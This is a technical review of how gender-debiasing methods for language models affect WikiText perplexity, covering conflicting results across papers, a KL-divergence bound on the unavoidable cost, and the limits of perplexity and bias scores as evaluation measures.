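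The WikiText-2 test set has 60 articles, so a tenth of it is about six. Some articles are easier to predict than others, so an average over six depends heavily on which six are used.

If the average loss per article had a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the standard error would be about 0.026 nats for 60 articles and 0.082 nats for six, or roughly 2.6% and 8.5% in perplexity. The first tenth also isn't a random sample of the tokens, because it consists of whole consecutive articles.

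The increase in perplexity from debiasing should vary less between samples than the baseline perplexity does, because the original and debiased models predict the same articles and a hard article raises both perplexities. But a small sample can still give a misleading result if the damage depends on the topic. For example, six articles that mention few people would miss most of the damage to gendered pronouns, and six biographies would exaggerate it.

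### Why does one Llama baseline exceed another by so much?

Limisiewicz and colleagues report a perplexity of 26.1 for LLaMA 7B on WikiText-103, while Dasu and colleagues report 6.78 for Llama 2 7B on WikiText-2. Llama 2's improvement over LLaMA explains only a small part of the gap. *Dual Debiasing*, a later paper by Limisiewicz and colleagues, reports a perplexity of 21.28 for Llama 2 7B on WikiText-103, which corresponds to a loss 1.14 nats per token higher than in Dasu and colleagues' test.

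WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same test articles, so the choice between them is unlikely to explain the gap. One team may have used the version that replaces rare words with placeholders, but placeholders make up only 0.4% of the tokens in WikiText-103. Each placeholder would have to add more than 280 nats of loss to account for the whole gap.

Measuring perplexity per word instead of per token would raise it from 6.78 to 21.28 only if Llama 2 used about 1.6 tokens per word, which seems high for English prose. Numerical precision is also unlikely to explain the difference. Limisiewicz and colleagues stored the original LLaMA models' weights in half precision and saw no significant effect on their results.

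Very short inputs could still explain the gap. Limisiewicz and colleagues say only which collection they used for the original test and where they got it, and neither team explains the gap. The perplexity increases they report are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

Dasu and colleagues' Llama 2 figures are also less precise than their three decimal places suggest. Every figure between 4 and 8 is a multiple of 1/32 rounded to three decimals (6.781 is 6.78125, for example), probably because of a low-precision number format. A step of 1/32 is about 0.5% of the baseline. They found a 0.0% increase in perplexity for FASP, the earlier head-pruning method, but the actual change could be almost as large as one step.

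### The conflicting results for INLP

None of these differences in testing comes close to explaining the conflict over INLP. Liu and colleagues tested it on four sizes of GPT-2, along with SentenceDebias and an equalizing loss. The equalizing loss fine-tunes the model with a penalty for giving paired words such as "he" and "she" different probabilities. These are the resulting perplexities on WikiText-2:

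| GPT-2 size | Baseline | INLP | SentenceDebias | Equalizing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.17 | 6.73 × 10¹⁶ | 2.67 × 10¹¹ | 1.09 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Medium | 18.46 | 1.68 × 10¹⁵ | 157.61 | 2.05 × 10³² |
| Large | 16.44 | 21.05 (+28.0%) | 16.47 (+0.2%) | 17.13 (+4.2%) |
| XL | 14.79 | 17.68 (+19.6%) | 15.21 (+2.9%) | 15.45 (+4.5%) |

A model can reach the largest perplexities, such as 6.73 × 10¹⁶, only by giving some of the correct tokens almost no probability. A simple loss of information can't explain these figures, because a model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257.

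A faulty perplexity script can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 small also did badly on another test. Its language modeling score on part of StereoSet fell from 89.47 to 40.98 after INLP, below the 50 expected from random guessing. The test was probably small, since 18 of the 20 language modeling scores in the paper are multiples of 1/57, but a fall of 48 points is too large to be noise.

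The number of INLP rounds is one possible cause, since Meade and colleagues had to limit GPT-2 to ten for stability. Liu and colleagues may have run into the same instability, as their description of their experiments doesn't give the number of rounds. Their language modeling score of 40.98 is close to the 40.69 in the early version of the survey, although the test items differed.

But too many rounds of INLP can't explain why SentenceDebias and the equalizing loss also failed, because SentenceDebias has no such rounds and the equalizing loss doesn't use projection. All three methods produced enormous perplexities on GPT-2 small and ordinary ones on GPT-2 large and XL. Even Liu and colleagues' own method, which adjusts only the embeddings of occupation words, doubled the perplexity of GPT-2 medium. This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that they set up the smaller models incorrectly.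 The footnote on the baseline methods' code doesn't help, because it lists the same repository twice.

On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Liu and colleagues' scores for the original GPT-2 small, INLP and SentenceDebias match the survey's to two decimal places on all nine tasks. The averages are 73.01, 73.06 and 72.63 in both papers. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so the scores probably come from the survey or from an exact rerun of its code.

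The perplexities apparently came from different models. On one part of SEAT, a test that compares a model's internal vectors, INLP's effect size is 0.866 in Liu and colleagues' paper and −0.029 in the survey. The matching GLUE scores therefore don't show that a model with a perplexity of 6.73 × 10¹⁶ can still learn the GLUE tasks.

The equalizing loss may offer some evidence on that point, because the survey didn't test it. After this training, GPT-2 small averaged 70.65 on GLUE, 2.4 points below the original model, despite a perplexity of 10⁴⁶. If both figures describe the same model, either most of its internal representations stayed usable or fine-tuning repaired them.

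Other results also suggest that INLP doesn't have to ruin GPT-2. When Xu and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 medium using the survey's code, the language modeling score fell by only 5 points. The survey's 41% is therefore the better estimate for INLP on GPT-2 small, at least with ten rounds. Something broke the small and medium models in Liu and colleagues' tests, but their results don't show that INLP normally does this.

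### Which measure of cost holds up best?

Researchers can also get different costs for the same debiased model. Xie and Lukasiewicz reran SentenceDebias and Self-Debias with the survey's code and default settings. Their bias scores for gender match the survey's exactly, so the debiased models were almost certainly the same. Only the perplexity test changed. Each cell gives the survey's figure first, then theirs:

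| Model and method | Increase in points | Perplexity cost | Added loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SentenceDebias | 35.3, 27.2 | 117%, 92% | 0.776, 0.651 |
| GPT-2, Self-Debias | 1.75, 1.81 | 5.8%, 6.1% | 0.056, 0.059 |
| BERT, SentenceDebias | 0.014, 0.014 | 0.3%, 0.3% | 0.003, 0.003 |
| BERT, Self-Debias | 1.03, 1.90 | 22.9%, 36.8% | 0.206, 0.314 |

The small perplexity increases hardly differ between the two tests, but the large ones do. Self-Debias raises BERT's perplexity by 23% in one test and 37% in the other. Input length may be part of the reason. In Xie and Lukasiewicz's runs, the increase was 23.5% with inputs of 128 tokens, 26.3% with 320 and 36.8% with 480. These runs also differed in the bias they targeted (religion, race and gender respectively), but that choice made almost no difference in the survey. Length can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because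 the survey used inputs of up to 488 tokens.

When the perplexity increase is large, reported results for the same method differ slightly less when expressed as added loss than as percentages. For SentenceDebias on GPT-2, the higher percentage is 28% above the lower one, while the higher added loss is 19% above the lower. An added loss of $\Delta$ nats is a fractional perplexity increase of $e^{\Delta}-1$, so percentages magnify large differences. For the conflicting INLP results, the added losses are 0.34 and 35.5 nats, a factor of about 100, while the percentages differ by a factor of more than a quadrillion.

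Both measures are still better than the raw change in perplexity points, which also depends on how hard the test text is. But neither can correct for a test that doesn't detect the damage, such as one with inputs too short to reveal a problem with long context.

Readers can compare a method's effect on perplexity across papers only if each paper reports the perplexity before and after debiasing, measured with the same script, and identifies the exact model and its numerical precision. Each paper also needs to report which articles were used, whether they were raw text, and how they were joined or split, along with the input length, the overlap, and any settings that control the method's strength, such as the number of INLP rounds.

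The paper should also give the total loss and the number of tokens and words in the text. Readers could then calculate the added loss per word and compare models with different tokenizers more fairly.

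## Must a fairer model predict WikiText worse?

If a model has correctly learned a gender skew that exists in WikiText, removing that skew has to make its predictions of WikiText slightly worse. The unavoidable increase in perplexity is probably no more than about 2%. When papers report increases of 5% to more than 100%, most of the increase likely comes from accidental damage to other predictions.

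### The price of giving up a correct skew

Suppose that at some point in a text the next word is $w$ with probability $P(w)$, and that a model has learned exactly these probabilities. Debiasing then changes them to $Q(w)$. The expected log-loss was $-\sum P(w)\ln P(w)$ and is now $-\sum P(w)\ln Q(w)$, so the expected increase is

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, because $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, and therefore

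$$-\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} \le \sum_w \big(Q(w) - P(w)\big) = 0$$

Any change to correct probabilities makes predictions worse on average, whatever the reason for the change.

Two examples with invented numbers show how large the effect could be. In the first, a pronoun follows an occupation word, and "he" is correct 80% of the time. A debiased model assigns "he" and "she" a probability of 50% each. The expected loss on that word rises by 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.193 nats. If one token in 200 is a pronoun of this kind, perplexity rises by about 0.1%.

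In the second example, the text has already introduced a queen, so "she" has a probability of 98%. If debiasing reduces this to 50%, the expected loss rises by about 0.595 nats. If 3% of all tokens are like this, perplexity rises by about 1.8%. Methods that keep factual gender are designed to avoid this increase.

An equal split would add at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, even if the text left no doubt about the pronoun.

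### How many words in WikiText are gendered?

Measured counts can replace the invented shares. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, found "he", "him" or "his" in 16.3 million sentences of English Wikipedia, and "she", "her" or "hers" in 4.82 million. They put Wikipedia at 2.5 billion words, so these pronouns make up at least 0.84% of its words. Male pronouns account for about 77% of these counts, close to the 80% in the first example.

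If gendered words make up 0.84% of the text, the first example raises perplexity by 0.16% and the second by 0.5%. The true share is higher, because the count includes each sentence only once per gender and leaves out nouns such as "king" and "actress". The count also covers all of Wikipedia, while WikiText has only Good and Featured articles.

WikiText-2 itself provides another minimum. Lu and colleagues found gendered pronouns or nouns in about 7,579 of its training sentences, so at least 0.36% of its tokens are gendered. But these "sentences" average 57 tokens, so many are probably whole paragraphs with several gendered words. The assumed 3% may be too high, but these counts don't rule it out.

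Other kinds of text have many more gendered words. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026), which swaps the genders in classic novels, counts 11.7% of the words in *Pride and Prejudice* and 8.5% in *The Great Gatsby* as gendered. If a model's loss rose by 0.595 nats on each gendered word, its perplexity per word would rise by 7.2% on the first novel and 5.2% on the second. Debiasing could therefore raise a model's perplexity noticeably on a novel even if it barely raised it on an encyclopedia.

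### Most reported costs are far too large

Dividing a reported increase in loss by ln 2 gives the smallest share of tokens that would have to be gendered for equal splits to explain it:

| Intervention | Perplexity cost | Minimum share of gendered tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CDA, recurrent network (Lu and colleagues) | +0.3% to +0.8% | 0.4% to 1.1% |
| CDA, GPT-2 small (Gupta and colleagues) | +5.7% | 8% |
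| DAMA, LLaMA 7B (Limisiewicz and colleagues) | +10.7% | 15% |
| INLP, GPT-2 small (Meade and colleagues) | +41.0% | 50% |
| SentenceDebias, GPT-2 small (Meade and colleagues) | +117.2% | 112% |
| Full fine-tuning, GPT-2 small (Xie and Lukasiewicz) | +175.6% | 146% |

Equal splits couldn't explain the last two increases even if every token in WikiText were gendered. Only the first row is consistent with the measured shares.

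CDA should raise perplexity even less than this calculation allows, because it swaps all the gendered words in a sentence together. "The queen lost her crown" becomes "The king lost his crown", so the model can still learn to use "she" for a queen. Half of the training mix is the original text, so a model that learned the mix perfectly would give each original sentence at least half of its previous probability. That adds at most 0.693 nats to the loss on the whole sentence, however many gendered words it has.

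The maximum for the 7,579 sentences in WikiText-2 is about 5,250 nats, which raises perplexity by 0.25% when spread over 2,088,628 tokens. The measured increases of 0.3% and 0.8% are fairly close to that limit, but Gupta and colleagues' 5.7% is more than 20 times as large in nats.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the original model's probabilities were correct. If the model gave probabilities $M$ instead, the change in expected loss is $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) - \text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)$, which can be negative. For example, suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 97% where 80% is correct. Changing it to 50% lowers the expected loss by 0.033 nats, and changing it to 80% lowers the loss by 0.225 nats.

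*Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) cites earlier work which found that language models can exaggerate the gender imbalances in their training data. Bordia and Bowman's results on WikiText-2 suggest a different error, in which the model gives individual words the wrong skews. The text their unmodified model generated was almost as skewed as the training text, with an average bias score of 0.70 compared with 0.80. But a word's score in the training text poorly predicted its score in the generated text. The slope between the two was 0.29, and only 0.15 when Bordia and Bowman counted gendered words at any distance and gave nearer ones more weight. Some of this mismatch is probably noise from rare words, but a model with the wrong skews could lose some of them without predicting worse.

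How much worse a fairer model predicts also depends on the definition of fairness. Tan and Celis counted how often pronouns share a sentence with occupation words. Their figures imply that about 85% of the pronouns appearing with male-dominated occupations are male, compared with 77% for female-dominated ones. A model that gives male and female pronouns equal probability for both groups loses about 0.21 nats per pronoun, while one that uses the combined male share of 81% for both loses only about 0.005.

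On Wikipedia, nearly all of the increase in perplexity from debiasing comes from the general excess of male pronouns, and very little from the difference between the two groups of occupations. Individual occupations surely differ more than these averages do, and a pronoun in the same sentence as an occupation may refer to someone other than the person who holds it.

Most debiasing methods change many predictions besides those of gendered words. Extra training on Wikipedia can also lower perplexity and hide an increase caused by debiasing.

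### The same training without the swaps

In *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the damage comes from swapping gendered words. They fine-tuned BERT on three sets of news text: one with gendered words unchanged, one with them swapped, and one with no gendered words.

Fine-tuning on the original and swapped texts raised perplexity by about the same amount, and fine-tuning on the text without gendered words raised it much more. On Llama 3.2 1B, all three texts had similar effects. The increase with swapped text therefore came mainly from fine-tuning itself, not from the swaps. The paper doesn't name the text used to measure perplexity, so this result is only indirect evidence about WikiText.

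Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that swapping pronouns also links gender to neutral phrases, such as "give us a call this afternoon". This can't be the main cause, because the text without gendered words did the most damage.

### Does correcting only the embeddings avoid the cost?

Liu and colleagues, whose INLP results conflict with Meade and colleagues' survey, argue that debiasing doesn't have to harm a model if it corrects only the word embeddings. They treat a model's gender prediction $Y$ as the product of an occupation word's embedding $X$ and the later layers $K$. If $x$ and $k$ are their current values and $x_0$ and $k_0$ the unbiased ones, the total bias has two parts:

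$$E[Y|x,k] - E[Y|x_0,k_0] = \big(E[Y|x,k] - E[Y|x_0,k]\big) + \big(E[Y|x_0,k] - E[Y|x_0,k_0]\big)$$

The first part comes from the embedding and the second from the later layers. They conclude that correcting the embedding removes the first part without degrading the model, and that other methods degrade it because they also change the layers.

The equation is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. It subtracts a term and adds it back, which is valid for any function. It also covers only the choice between "he" and "she", while perplexity depends on every prediction the model makes. Changing the embeddings can make the later layers predict worse, as happened in Lu and colleagues' recurrent network. Liu and colleagues also treat an equal split between "he" and "she" as the correct prediction, so their method raises perplexity wherever WikiText is skewed toward one of them.

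Their method is called DAMP. For each occupation, GPT-2 writes 500 short openings in which both "he" and "she" are plausible next words. DAMP then adjusts the occupation's embedding to make the two equally likely, with a penalty for moving it far from its original position. These are the results on WikiText-2 and on a small part of StereoSet:

| GPT-2 size | Perplexity | Cost | Stereotype score |
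|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.17 → 26.28 | +4.4% | 55.77 → 49.02 |
| Medium | 18.46 → 36.92 | +100.0% | 53.66 → 46.34 |
| Large | 16.44 → 16.53 | +0.5% | 52.08 → 50.00 |
| XL | 14.79 → 14.96 | +1.2% | 55.10 → 51.02 |

The perplexity increases for the two larger models are small enough that they could be mostly an unavoidable effect of making a model fairer. But there is little evidence that DAMP made these models fairer. The large model's improvement matches a change from 25 to 24 stereotypical choices on 48 test items, and the XL model's improvement matches a change of two items out of 49. Liu and colleagues also report SEAT scores for the debiased models, but none for the originals.

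The medium model's perplexity doubled when its embeddings were corrected, but its StereoSet language modeling score stayed at exactly 71.93. The doubling contradicts the claim that the correction is harmless, and the paper doesn't discuss it. The setup may have been faulty, as it may have been for the competing methods.

DAMP's changes aren't confined to occupations either. GPT-2 splits both "jeweler" and "entertainer" into several tokens, the last of which is "er", a token that many unrelated words also contain. DAMP gives that token the average of the corrected embeddings. GPT-2 also uses the same embeddings for input and output, so changing a token's embedding can alter its probability throughout a text. These features may explain some of the small model's 4.4%, but all four sizes share them, so they don't explain why only the medium model's perplexity doubled.

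### Is there an unavoidable "alignment tax"?

Some researchers think debiasing always reduces a model's general ability, a loss they call an alignment tax. The term is also common in work on safety training, where *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes the tax as inevitable.

*Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning* (Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing debiasing methods face "fundamental trade-offs", particularly in smaller models. The researchers applied several methods to GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, and tested truthfulness, toxicity and knowledge, but not WikiText perplexity. They report that scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell in 76% of comparisons for GPT-2, 67% for Phi-2 and 57% for Llama 2.

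These percentages are weak evidence that debiasing harms smaller models more. The accompanying table has 35 comparisons per model, and scores fell in 20 (57%) for GPT-2, 30 (86%) for Phi-2 and 19 (54%) for Llama 2. GPT-2 is the smallest of the three, but its scores did not fall most often. It also had almost no knowledge to lose on MMLU-Pro, since the original model scored 10.5% overall, about what guessing would give when most questions have ten options.

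Debiasing can also do real damage that fairness doesn't require. After gender debiasing with SentenceDebias, 94.9% of GPT-2's responses contained repetitive text, up from 1.4%, but a model can give "he" and "she" equal probabilities without producing repetitive text.

Korkmaz and colleagues don't conclude that the loss in performance is unavoidable. Their method trains a model to tell good summaries of Reddit posts from toxic or inaccurate ones. For Llama 2, it reduced the average toxicity of summaries from 0.083 to 0.068 and raised their faithfulness to the original post from 0.040 to 0.325. However, much of the gain in faithfulness may come from training on the same kind of summaries used in the test. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the model has fewer stereotypes.

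Liu, Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the large datasets needed for debiasing "inevitably" make a model forget. They tried two common remedies on BERT. Adding ordinary text to the training data raised perplexity further, and penalizing changes to the model's predictions made little difference. On Llama 3.2 1B, the penalty prevented the model from becoming fair, and perplexity still rose from 19 to 40.

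This is good evidence that their kind of training makes a model predict WikiText worse, but not that every kind must. They trained for up to 400 passes over sets of 10,000 samples, whereas Xie and Lukasiewicz's prompt tuning reduced GPT-2's stereotype score in two passes and raised its perplexity by only 3.2%.

Performance on other tasks can improve. *Self-Debias* (2026), which shares its name with the older prompting method, trains a model to correct its own reasoning. Using extra computation for these corrections raised its score on school math problems from 87.6 to 89.5 and its fairness score on CrowS-Pairs from 71.2 to 72.2. This doesn't conflict with the divergence argument, because a model can solve more math problems and still be slightly worse at predicting pronouns in Wikipedia.

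## Does a small rise in perplexity show that a debiasing method worked?

A small rise in perplexity shows that the model still predicts encyclopedia text about as well as before. This makes it less likely that a better bias score comes from a broken model. But it doesn't show that the model became fairer or still works well on other kinds of text.

### How a broken model can look fair

A model damaged so badly that it answers at random gets a perfect stereotype score of 50% on StereoSet. Nadeem and colleagues designed icat, StereoSet's combined score, so that such a model scores 50 instead of 100. But partial damage can still raise icat if the original model is strongly biased. On the gender items, the unmodified Llama 3 8B in the BiasEdit tests had a language modeling score of 95.81 and a stereotype score of 72.25, for an icat of 53.2. If it answered half of the items at random, its language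 modeling score would fall to 72.9 and its stereotype score to 61.1, and its icat would rise to 56.7.

Scores based on generated text have the same weakness. Dasu and colleagues provide the clearest case. They compared several ways of choosing which attention heads to remove from GPT-Neo 125M. In one, they removed up to 20% of the heads at random and kept the best result.

| How the heads were chosen | Bias | WikiText-2 perplexity |
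|---|---|---|
| No heads removed | 0.399 | 35.6 |
| Smallest gradients | 0.335 | 50.9 |
| Attention Pruning | 0.241 | 41.9 |
| FASP | 0.221 | 47.2 |
| Smallest weights | 0.193 | 5.2 million |
| At random | 0.168 | 54.3 million |

Random removal reduces bias the most, by 58%, but it leaves the model with a perplexity about a thousand times what it would get by giving every token the same probability. Its bias score is low because it produces meaningless text, which is about equally non-toxic whichever group the prompt mentions.

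GPT-Neo 125M's perplexity also rises easily. Dasu and colleagues switched off random sets of its attention heads to train their search, and the median perplexity across those sets was 339 on the validation text.

However, a broken model doesn't always get a good bias score. Removing the attention heads with the smallest weights from GPT-Neo 1.3B raised its perplexity from 17 to 51,667, but its bias score fell only from 0.435 to 0.384. Researchers therefore can't use the bias score to tell whether a model still works, and need a separate check such as perplexity.

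Even with that check, a moderate rise in perplexity can accompany a bias reduction that has little to do with finding biased heads. On GPT-2, the best random set of heads lowered bias by 27% and raised perplexity by 29%. FASP, which selects heads for their effect on bias, lowered bias by 33% and raised perplexity by 33%. Keeping only the best of several random sets makes the random method look better than it typically is, but the comparison still suggests that much of FASP's bias reduction doesn't depend on how it selects heads.

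### Why a low cost proves little

A small rise in perplexity doesn't show that a debiasing method worked, because a method that does nothing won't raise perplexity at all. MEMIT, for example, left LLaMA 7B's perplexity unchanged but also left most of its gender bias in place. Researchers can make the rise smaller for almost any method by applying it more weakly.

Even a successful method should raise perplexity only slightly, since removing a gender skew probably doesn't require an increase of more than about 2%. A 1% increase could therefore come from a method that worked perfectly or from one that barely changed the model, and only the bias tests can distinguish the two.

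A small rise in perplexity can also hide serious errors on a few words, because perplexity averages over all tokens. After "The boy stayed up because", DAMA cut the probability of "he" from 54% to 9%. Errors of that size on one token in 1,000 would raise WikiText perplexity by less than 0.2%.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove an extreme version of this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Suppose a model confidently and correctly copies a very long string of zeros and ones, then has to copy the same string with one bit changed. In most common transformer designs, changing one bit in a long enough string hardly affects the model's predictions, so the model writes out the original string and gets the changed bit wrong.

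A copy of a bit string with one bit changed has almost the same perplexity as a correct copy, because perplexity averages the loss over the whole string. If the model gave the changed bit a probability of 1 in 1,000, the loss on that bit would be 6.9 nats. In a string of 10,000 bits, this would add only 0.0007 nats to the average loss per bit. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B.

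### When the better model has a higher perplexity

Averaging isn't the only problem. Perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as how often it is right. Veličković and colleagues show this with a model that chooses between two answers, is right a share $a$ of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$:

$$\ln \text{PPL} = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and assigns each of its answers a probability of 80%, which gives it a perplexity of 1.65. A second model is right 85% of the time but assigns each of its answers a probability of 99%, which gives it a perplexity of 2.01. The second model is more accurate but has a higher perplexity because it assigns such a high probability to its wrong answers.

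Veličković and colleagues then looked for this effect in a real training run. They trained a transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy of the model every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, like those in training, copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

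Debiasing could produce a similar mismatch, because an intervention can change a model's confidence, and therefore its perplexity, without changing its best guess at any position. But these experiments used artificial tasks, so they don't show how often perplexity misranks debiased models on Wikipedia text.

### Looking at individual tokens

A natural response is to look at the tokens separately. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairs of sentences that differ in only a few words, including 1,286 pairs from CrowS-Pairs. In one pair, one sentence says that the poor are ignorant about handling money, and the other says the same of the rich.

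They put both sentences into a prompt that labels one as a stereotype and the other as a counter-stereotype, then made a second prompt with the sentences switched. If a model recognizes the stereotype, the correctly labeled prompt should have the lower perplexity. If that recognition is the reason for the lower perplexity, most of the difference should come from the words "poor" and "rich".

Across four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the group words contributed more to the difference than a typical word did, but they accounted for at most about half of it. Even the periods at the ends of the sentences contributed. Prins and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and how much of the difference came from the expected words.

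The limit of one half may partly come from the formula, which averages the shares of the key words. If two key words together explain the whole difference, their average share is 50%. The formula can't be the full explanation, because the reported values are higher on a task about ambiguous sentences, which often have more than two key words.

They also measure each token by the inverse of its probability instead of the logarithm, which gives rare words a very large influence. A fall in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 raises this measure by 2, while a fall from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000 raises it by 1,000. Each fall adds 0.69 nats to the log-loss.

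Prins and colleagues caution that recognizing a stereotype may depend on the meaning of the whole sentence, so the model's response to other words isn't necessarily an error. They also didn't test any debiased models, but the same approach could show whether the added loss on WikiText falls on gendered words, where some of it is unavoidable, or on words such as dates and place names, where it is accidental damage.

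### Predicting text and writing it

Perplexity on WikiText measures how well a model predicts text from preceding words that a human wrote. When a model generates text, it has to continue from its own earlier output, so one poor choice can lead to another, and the model may end up repeating itself. A small rise in perplexity doesn't rule this out, and neither do stable GLUE scores, because neither test requires the model to write anything.

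Measuring the perplexity of the model's own writing doesn't solve the problem. Macocco and colleagues used prompting, fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering to make eight models write about particular concepts, such as carrots. An outside model calculated the perplexity of the text, and a larger one rated its fluency from 0 to 2. The fluency ratings exactly matched those of human raters in about 85% of the 1,188 cases where a comparison was possible.

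Across 48 combinations of model and method, including the unmodified models, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. For the share of distinct words in a text, it was 0.81. These are some of their examples:

| Generated text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Repeats over and over that carrots are carrot | 4.29 |
| Two simple, correct sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A fluent statement about London's population | 14.41 |
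| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The repetitive text has the lowest perplexity because it is easy to predict. The question is grammatical but has the highest perplexity because it is short and uses "carrot" in an unexpected place. A debiasing method that made a model repeat itself could therefore appear to improve the model's writing.

### Does reducing one bias increase another?

Debiasing one attribute can also affect biases that nobody was trying to change. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), Chand, Baca and Ferrara tested this on ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They used four methods:

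- Logit steering projects one bias direction out of the second-to-last layer.
- Activation patching does the same in each of the last five layers.
- BiasEdit changes the weights of one layer.
- Prompt debiasing tells the model to avoid a particular bias and gives examples.

The study applied each debiasing method to each model four times, once each to target gender, profession, race and religion bias. After each of the 160 experiments, it measured all four biases with StereoSet.

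The icat score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. For the other three biases, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of the measurements, far more than chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. For example, targeting race lowered the icat score for profession by 3.2 points on average.

The 31.5% doesn't measure how often reducing one bias increased another, since icat also falls when a model gets worse at recognizing meaningful text. Chand and colleagues plot the stereotype scores separately. In many experiments, though they don't report how many, the score fell for the targeted bias and rose for another.

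Most of the methods did not reliably reduce even the targeted bias. BiasEdit lowered its stereotype score in 72.5% of experiments, but prompting did so in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. Random changes would lower it about half the time. BiasEdit's result may be too favorable, because Chand and colleagues appear to have trained it on some of the StereoSet items they used for testing.

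Averaged over all methods and targets, the language modeling score fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally had larger drops. Qwen 2.5 3B became more biased and less coherent. A BiasEdit experiment produced one of the three largest reductions in an untargeted bias, but the model's language modeling score fell by more than 20%, so much of that reduction may just result from damage to the model.

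Chand and colleagues' version of this score is also more lenient than the original because it counts an item as correct if the model prefers either of the two meaningful sentences to the unrelated one. A model that ranked the three sentences at random would succeed two thirds of the time, not half as they state, so the score has less room to fall when debiasing damages the model.

One proposed explanation for the side effects is that models don't store gender, race and religion separately. That is plausible, but general damage could produce some of the same results. Projecting out a random direction and measuring how much the four scores change would be a useful control. Religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest side effects, but it has only 78 test items, so one changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points.

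Side effects can also be beneficial. Attention Pruning, for example, lowered four other bias scores as well as the one for gender.

A WikiText test would probably have detected the 20% fall in the language modeling score, but it would have missed the changes in other biases. If debiasing for gender strengthened a stereotype about a religion and changed the loss by 0.69 nats on one token in 10,000, perplexity would change by about 0.007%. Perplexity could even fall if the article contained the stereotyped word.

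### What newer evaluations measure

Some recent evaluations judge a model's answers instead of its probabilities. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares eight debiasing methods on seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. Four methods use prompts, such as asking the model to reason step by step while avoiding bias. The other four change the model's weights, and the researchers could not apply those to GPT-4o mini.

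The bias-free score is the share of answers that avoid the stereotype, measured on 15,678 BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to answer and 10,195 five-turn conversations from FairMT-Bench. One BBQ question describes an office shared by a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair, and asks who is productive. A BBQ answer counts as avoiding the stereotype if it chooses the anti-stereotype or says the question can't be answered.

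GPT-4o mini sorted the BBQ answers and, with the help of two safety tools, judged the conversations. Xu and colleagues discarded replies that didn't address the question, about 4% of those in FairMT-Bench. Without this step, broken output can be counted as fair.

On both datasets, prompting had a higher average score than changing the weights for all six models tested with both kinds of method. This may depend on the task. When Macocco and colleagues tried to make models less toxic, activation steering worked better than both prompting and fine-tuning.

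BiasFreeBench doesn't use perplexity. To check for damage from the weight-changing methods, it uses three tests of other abilities, including BoolQ's yes/no questions and COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects. The check was most revealing for Task Vector, a method that trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights:

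| Model | Bias-free score on BBQ | BoolQ accuracy | COPA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4 → 82.8 | 85.4 → 62.8 | 94 → 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2 → 90.0 | 82.0 → 71.0 | 95 → 61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.3 → 64.6 | 85.1 → 70.6 | 93 → 80 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 53.9 → 93.9 | 82.1 → 70.5 | 94 → 79 |

Random guessing on COPA would score 50%, so Llama and Mistral lost most of their ability on that test. Ordinary fine-tuning on anti-stereotypical answers changed these models' COPA scores by at most two points, but it didn't raise any of their BBQ scores by more than 0.2 points.

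The bias-free score has a problem similar to the random-model problem, because a model that answered "I can't tell" to everything would score 100%. That answer is right for every BBQ question Xu and colleagues used, but they left out the BBQ questions that contain enough information to answer, which would have exposed such a model. They also didn't run the ability tests on the prompting methods, which matters because prompting can do damage too, as *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* found for Llama 3.1 8B on answerable questions.

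### Why keep measuring perplexity?

Measuring perplexity takes little compute. The WikiText-2 test set has about 246,000 tokens, which the model processes without generating any text. Testing one of the prompting methods in BiasFreeBench on Llama 3.1 8B took about 6.9 million tokens for BBQ alone, not counting those GPT-4o mini used to judge each answer three times.

Perplexity is very good at detecting severe damage, such as that to the randomly pruned GPT-Neo 125M. It can also reveal moderate damage that the language modeling score misses, as it did for INLP on GPT-2.

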